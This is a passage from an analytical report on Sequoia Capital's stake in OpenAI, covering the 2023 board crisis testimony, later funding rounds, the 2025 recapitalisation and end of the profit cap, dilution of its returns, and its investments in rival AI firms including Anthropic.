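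Nadella testified that he had feared employees would leave en masse and had tried to hire Altman and Brockman to keep them from starting a company or joining a rival. "We wanted to hang on to the band," he said, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud*. He also said he had needed to be the adult in the room and help Altman return, The American Bazaar reported.

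Altman testified that he had been tempted to do research at Microsoft, where he could have "made a ton of money", but returned because he cared about OpenAI's mission and people, according to Lopatto and Field's *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) says only that he came back after employees protested. Altman and Microsoft were both defending themselves against claims that commercial interests had corrupted the nonprofit, so they had a motive to emphasise the staff's role and play down the investors'.

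The advisory jury sided with Altman, and the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*.

Sequoia does not seem to appear in The Verge's descriptions of the exhibits released up to 1 May 2026, or in GeekWire's accounts of the documents about Microsoft. This is only weak evidence that Sequoia did little, because the exhibits in The Verge's list mostly concern OpenAI's early years, and GeekWire noted that the filings it examined were a partial record selected to support Musk's case. Musk was suing Microsoft, not Sequoia, so his lawyers also had little reason to present Sequoia's messages.

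### Whether investors overrode the nonprofit

Altman's return can look like a victory for investors over the nonprofit. The investors wanted him back and a new board, and they got most of this within five days. Before the outcome was known, Kahn argued that if the directors asked Altman to return and then resigned, it would prove that OpenAI could not take billions of dollars from a large technology company and remain free of its control.

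The text messages about possible directors give this argument some support. According to GeekWire, Nadella testified that he had objected to Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. Neither joined the board. Sue Desmond-Hellmann, whom Nadella had suggested, became a director in March 2024.

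But Microsoft did not get everything it wanted. Summers joined the board despite Smith's doubts, D'Angelo stayed on it, and Altman had to accept an investigation into his conduct. Meyer (2023) wrote in *OpenAI's ongoing uncertainty is a gift to the company's rivals* that the enlarged board OpenAI was planning would have no seats for Microsoft or the other investors. Microsoft got only a non-voting observer position.

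The evidence better supports a second explanation, that employees and Microsoft decided the matter and the venture firms had little effect of their own. Investors had been pressing the board since Saturday, yet on Sunday night it appointed Shear instead of reinstating Altman. It reached an agreement only after nearly all the staff had threatened to leave and Microsoft had offered them jobs. The order of events does not prove why the board settled, especially since the venture firms kept up their pressure throughout. Sutskever's testimony strengthens the explanation, because the danger he described came from losing the company's staff.

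Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor, but its leverage came mostly from its ability to hire OpenAI's staff and supply computing power, which no venture firm could match. Thrive had some influence of its own through the pending share sale, which gave employees a financial reason to want Altman back.

Sequoia had no comparable leverage. Its promise to support a new company run by Altman would have mattered more if Microsoft had not offered to hire him. Sequoia's contacts with Microsoft could have had an indirect effect, but Nadella was already in touch with Altman early on Saturday and had billions of dollars at stake, so he probably needed little encouragement.

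## Sequoia's later investments and the end of the profit cap, 2024 to 2026

Before the crisis, Sequoia is only known to have bought existing holders' shares. Since then it has joined at least two primary rounds, and probably a third. Bloomberg Law's *VCs Break Taboo by Backing Both Anthropic, OpenAI in AI Battle* (2026) says only that the firm has invested in "several" of OpenAI's rounds since 2021. The main transactions since October 2024 were:

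| Date | Transaction | Valuation | Sequoia named as a buyer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | $6.6 billion primary round | $157 billion | No |
| August 2025 | $8.3 billion, part of a $40 billion primary round | $300 billion | Yes, in press reports |
| October 2025 | $6.6 billion tender offer | $500 billion | No |
| March 2026 | $122 billion primary round | $852 billion | Yes, by OpenAI |
| November 2026 | Primary round, $15 billion raised by 12 November | $1.25 trillion | Yes, in one press report |

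### The evidence for each purchase

Thrive Capital led the October 2024 round. Press reports listed Microsoft, Nvidia, SoftBank, Khosla Ventures and Tiger Global among the buyers, but not Sequoia. OpenAI did not publish a list, so a small purchase by Sequoia could have gone unreported.

Sequoia invested in OpenAI's $8.3 billion funding round in August 2025, according to Smith (2025), in *OpenAI's latest funding round was so popular early investors were reportedly miffed*, who drew on the New York Times. The investment firm Dragoneer put in $2.8 billion. Sequoia and at least ten other investors shared the remaining $5.5 billion, which bought about 1.8% of OpenAI. Investors had asked for five times the amount on offer, and OpenAI gave many of its early backers smaller allocations to make room for new ones. Smith does not say whether Sequoia got less than it wanted.

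In the October 2025 tender offer, employees sold $6.6 billion of shares to Thrive, SoftBank, Dragoneer, the Abu Dhabi fund MGX and T. Rowe Price. Sequoia was not among the reported buyers. The October 2024 round also raised $6.6 billion, but the match is a coincidence.

Sequoia's purchase in the March 2026 round is its best documented, because OpenAI (2026) named the firm in its announcement. OpenAI listed Sequoia alphabetically among 19 institutions, below the companies that led the round, and gave no amounts for the 19. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026), Amazon committed $50 billion and Nvidia and SoftBank $30 billion each, which left $12 billion for everyone else. More than $3 billion came from individuals who invested through banks. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Set to Raise $10 Billion From MGX, Coatue, Thrive* (2026) put the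 venture investors' share at about $10 billion, or 1.2% of the company. Sequoia split that with more than 20 other firms, so it probably bought a small fraction of one percent of OpenAI.

Sequoia's part in the November 2026 round is less certain. Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026) named only SoftBank and MGX as participants. *AI风向生变？* (2026), from the Chinese newswire Cailian Press (财联社), named Coatue and T. Rowe Price as contributors to the first $11 billion and listed Sequoia, SoftBank, Founders Fund and Andreessen Horowitz as other investors in the round. Sequoia may therefore have been due to pay in a later instalment.

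Cailian Press credited its account to unnamed media, most likely Bloomberg, which broke the story. Deutscher wrote in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (2026) that Bloomberg's sources had not named the backers. She published within hours of the first report, so Bloomberg may have added the names later. By 12 November the total had reached $15 billion, according to a social media post that cited CNBC and was reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). Cailian Press expected the round to reach $20 billion at most.

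### What investors could ask for in return for new money

By 2023, Sequoia had already paid for its stake in OpenAI, so it had little left to withhold. New investors can set conditions before they put money in, and OpenAI needed far more money after 2023 than before. The investors in its next two large rounds used this leverage to press for an end to the profit cap.

OpenAI took the October 2024 money as convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares when certain conditions are met. The main condition was that OpenAI restructure within two years and remove the profit cap. Press accounts differed on whether, if it failed, investors could ask for their money back or the investment would become ordinary debt. Either outcome would have been difficult for OpenAI because it was spending the money on computing. These rights belonged to the buyers in that round, so Sequoia probably did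 not have them.

SoftBank negotiated a similar term in 2025. It agreed to provide up to $40 billion, with $10 billion of that planned to come from other investors. If OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year, the total could fall to $20 billion. The August purchase that Sequoia joined was part of this round, but the reported right to cut the funding was SoftBank's. There is no sign that Sequoia set its own condition. Demand was five times the supply, so OpenAI could easily have replaced a venture firm that tried to set one.

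Sequoia still stood to benefit from what the others had negotiated, because returns on its older units were also capped. It did not need to make any threats itself, so it is hard to tell from the outcome how much influence it had.

Smith noted that the restructuring needed Microsoft's approval, which fits the formal right over structural changes that Microsoft had held since 2019. Microsoft could block the plan, whereas SoftBank could only make it expensive for OpenAI to abandon.

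OpenAI's first plan would have given the new investors a business free of the nonprofit's control, but in May 2025, after discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in charge. SoftBank still paid the last $22.5 billion of its investment that December, which suggests that removing the profit cap mattered more to it than ending the nonprofit's control.

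Some of OpenAI's funding was still conditional after the restructuring. According to Bloomberg Law, $35 billion of the $50 billion that Amazon promised in March 2026 depends on OpenAI either going public or reaching a technological milestone.

OpenAI sought a valuation of $1.4 trillion for its latest round but lowered it to $1.25 trillion after some investors objected, according to a Financial Times report cited in *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead* (Dina, 2026). Nobody has reported whether Sequoia objected. AI shares were falling at the time, and OpenAI could no longer choose among investors as it had in August 2025.

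### The October 2025 recapitalisation

OpenAI completed the recapitalisation on 28 October 2025. The business became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation. Directors of this type of US for-profit company must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Investors and employees exchanged their capped stakes for ordinary stock, which has no upper limit on its value.

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, gave up its claim to all profits above the caps. In return it received about 26% of the company, worth roughly $130 billion at the time, and a warrant for more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Microsoft held about 27%. Employees and the remaining investors, including Sequoia, held the other 47%, and OpenAI did not break that figure down.

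Whether this was a good trade for the nonprofit depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. The Foundation now shares in any gain from the start, whereas under the old structure it had to wait until investors reached their caps. But if OpenAI became extraordinarily valuable, the old terms would have given the nonprofit nearly all of the gains above those caps, while the new terms leave most of them with investors and employees. The warrant makes up for some of that loss.

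Special voting rights let the Foundation appoint all the directors of OpenAI Group and remove them at any time, whatever the size of its stake. The March 2026 round alone would reduce a 26% holding to about 22% once all the promised money arrived, but the Foundation would still choose the board. Under commitments OpenAI made to the attorneys general, the directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on questions of safety and security.

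If OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive again, Sequoia still could not vote to reinstate him. It could appeal to the Foundation, which could replace the directors, but the two boards have mostly the same members.

Sequoia's legal position is better than it was in 2023, when the directors owed their duties to the nonprofit and not to investors. The directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation must balance shareholders' financial interests against the public purpose and the interests of other people the company affects. A shareholder who thinks the directors have ignored its interests altogether can now bring a recognised claim.

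The claim is still hard to win. Delaware law protects directors who make an informed and disinterested decision, unless no person of sound judgment would have approved it. The shareholders who sue over that balance must also together own at least 2% of the company, or $25 billion in shares at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Sequoia may well hold less than that, in which case it would need other investors to join the suit.

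That hurdle would almost disappear if OpenAI went public, because shareholders of a listed company need only 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026, and its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff in August that it would be public in 2027, Dina reported. Altman said a month later that going public right then would be "ill-advised".

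Delaware law also lets shareholders inspect certain company records for a proper purpose and, if their shares carry votes, usually lets them vote on mergers. OpenAI's contracts with its investors may expand or restrict these rights.

### Why Sequoia's return cannot be calculated

Sequoia bought shares in April 2023 at a valuation of $27 billion to $29 billion. From the middle of that range to the latest price, OpenAI's valuation has risen about 45-fold:

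$1,250 billion ÷ $28 billion = 44.6.

It would be wrong to conclude that each dollar Sequoia spent in 2023 is now worth $45. A company's valuation rises partly because investors put new money into it, and they receive new shares in exchange. Existing holders keep the same number of shares but own a smaller part of the company, which is called dilution. For a single round,

new percentage = old percentage × (valuation before the new money ÷ valuation after it).

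In March 2026 OpenAI was worth $730 billion before the $122 billion came in and $852 billion afterwards. A holder with 1% and no new purchases therefore ended up with 0.86%, assuming that OpenAI receives all the money promised. Applying the same sum to the October 2024 and 2025 rounds as well gives

1% × (150.4 ÷ 157) × (260 ÷ 300) × (730 ÷ 852) = 0.71%.

These three rounds alone cut the 45-fold gain to about 32-fold. The tender offers don't affect the result because they involved no new shares. The latest round doesn't reduce it either, since the $1.25 trillion excludes the new money, according to Dina.

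Even the 32-fold figure only illustrates a possible return and is not an estimate of what Sequoia earned. OpenAI has also issued shares to employees, which dilutes everyone else. The recapitalisation adds more uncertainty, because OpenAI converted units with different caps into one kind of stock and gave the nonprofit about a quarter of the company, and the number of shares Sequoia received for each unit is not public.

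With a cap of nine times the investment, $10 million invested in 2023 could have returned at most $90 million. A 32-fold gain would be worth about $320 million, so removing the cap would have been worth up to $230 million to that investor. The benefit would have been smaller if OpenAI gave holders with low caps fewer shares to account for the difference in caps.

Sequoia also bought at several prices. A firm that invested $50 million in April 2023 and $500 million in August 2025 would have made about 32 times its money on the first purchase and 3.6 times on the second, or roughly six times overall. Without knowing how much Sequoia paid each time, outsiders can't calculate its average return. Any gain remains on paper until Sequoia sells.

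An OpenAI ownership table that circulated in April 2026 was an unofficial reconstruction. Anyone compiling such a table has to guess the amounts invested, the conversion terms and the shares issued to staff, so its figures are not a reliable source for Sequoia's stake.

### Stakes in rival companies

Venture firms traditionally avoided backing direct competitors, partly because a startup's investors often see its confidential plans. Sequoia had departed from this custom by 2024, when it invested in Elon Musk's AI company, xAI. That September it also backed Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever founded after leaving OpenAI.

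A few weeks later, according to Reuters, OpenAI asked the investors in its $6.6 billion round not to fund five companies: Anthropic, xAI, Safe Superintelligence, the search company Perplexity, and Glean, which makes search software for businesses. Sequoia already had stakes in xAI, Safe Superintelligence and Glean. This could explain why it was not named among the round's investors, though it may simply have thought the price was too high.

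Altman later described the restriction more narrowly. He said in the litigation with Musk that OpenAI did not forbid investors from backing rivals, but that those who did could lose access to its confidential information, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). He called this an "industry standard" protection. Both accounts could be accurate, since OpenAI might have informally asked investors for more than its contracts required.

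Sequoia first invested in Anthropic, the developer of Claude and OpenAI's closest competitor, in February 2026. The Decoder linked the decision to the firm's change of leadership a few months earlier, when Lin and Grady took over. Storyboard18, an Indian business news site, described the investment as notable because Sequoia already backed two of Anthropic's direct rivals, OpenAI and xAI.

Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Finalizes $30 Billion Funding at $380 Billion Value* (2026) confirmed that Sequoia took part in the February round but did not give the amount. Anthropic raised another $65 billion in May at a valuation of $965 billion, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI拟融资至多300亿美元，投前估值1.25万亿美元* (2026), a Chinese summary of CNBC's reporting. Before dilution, that is about two and a half times the February price. By November, investors were discussing a valuation of $1.2 trillion to $1.5 trillion for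 Anthropic's planned listing, close to OpenAI's valuation.

Coatue, Dragoneer, MGX, D. E. Shaw, Microsoft and Nvidia also invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic during the first quarter of 2026. OpenAI could hardly have excluded every investor with a stake in Anthropic while trying to raise $122 billion, and it accepted Sequoia's money less than seven weeks after the Anthropic deal closed. It is not known whether Sequoia lost access to any confidential information because of its investment in Anthropic.
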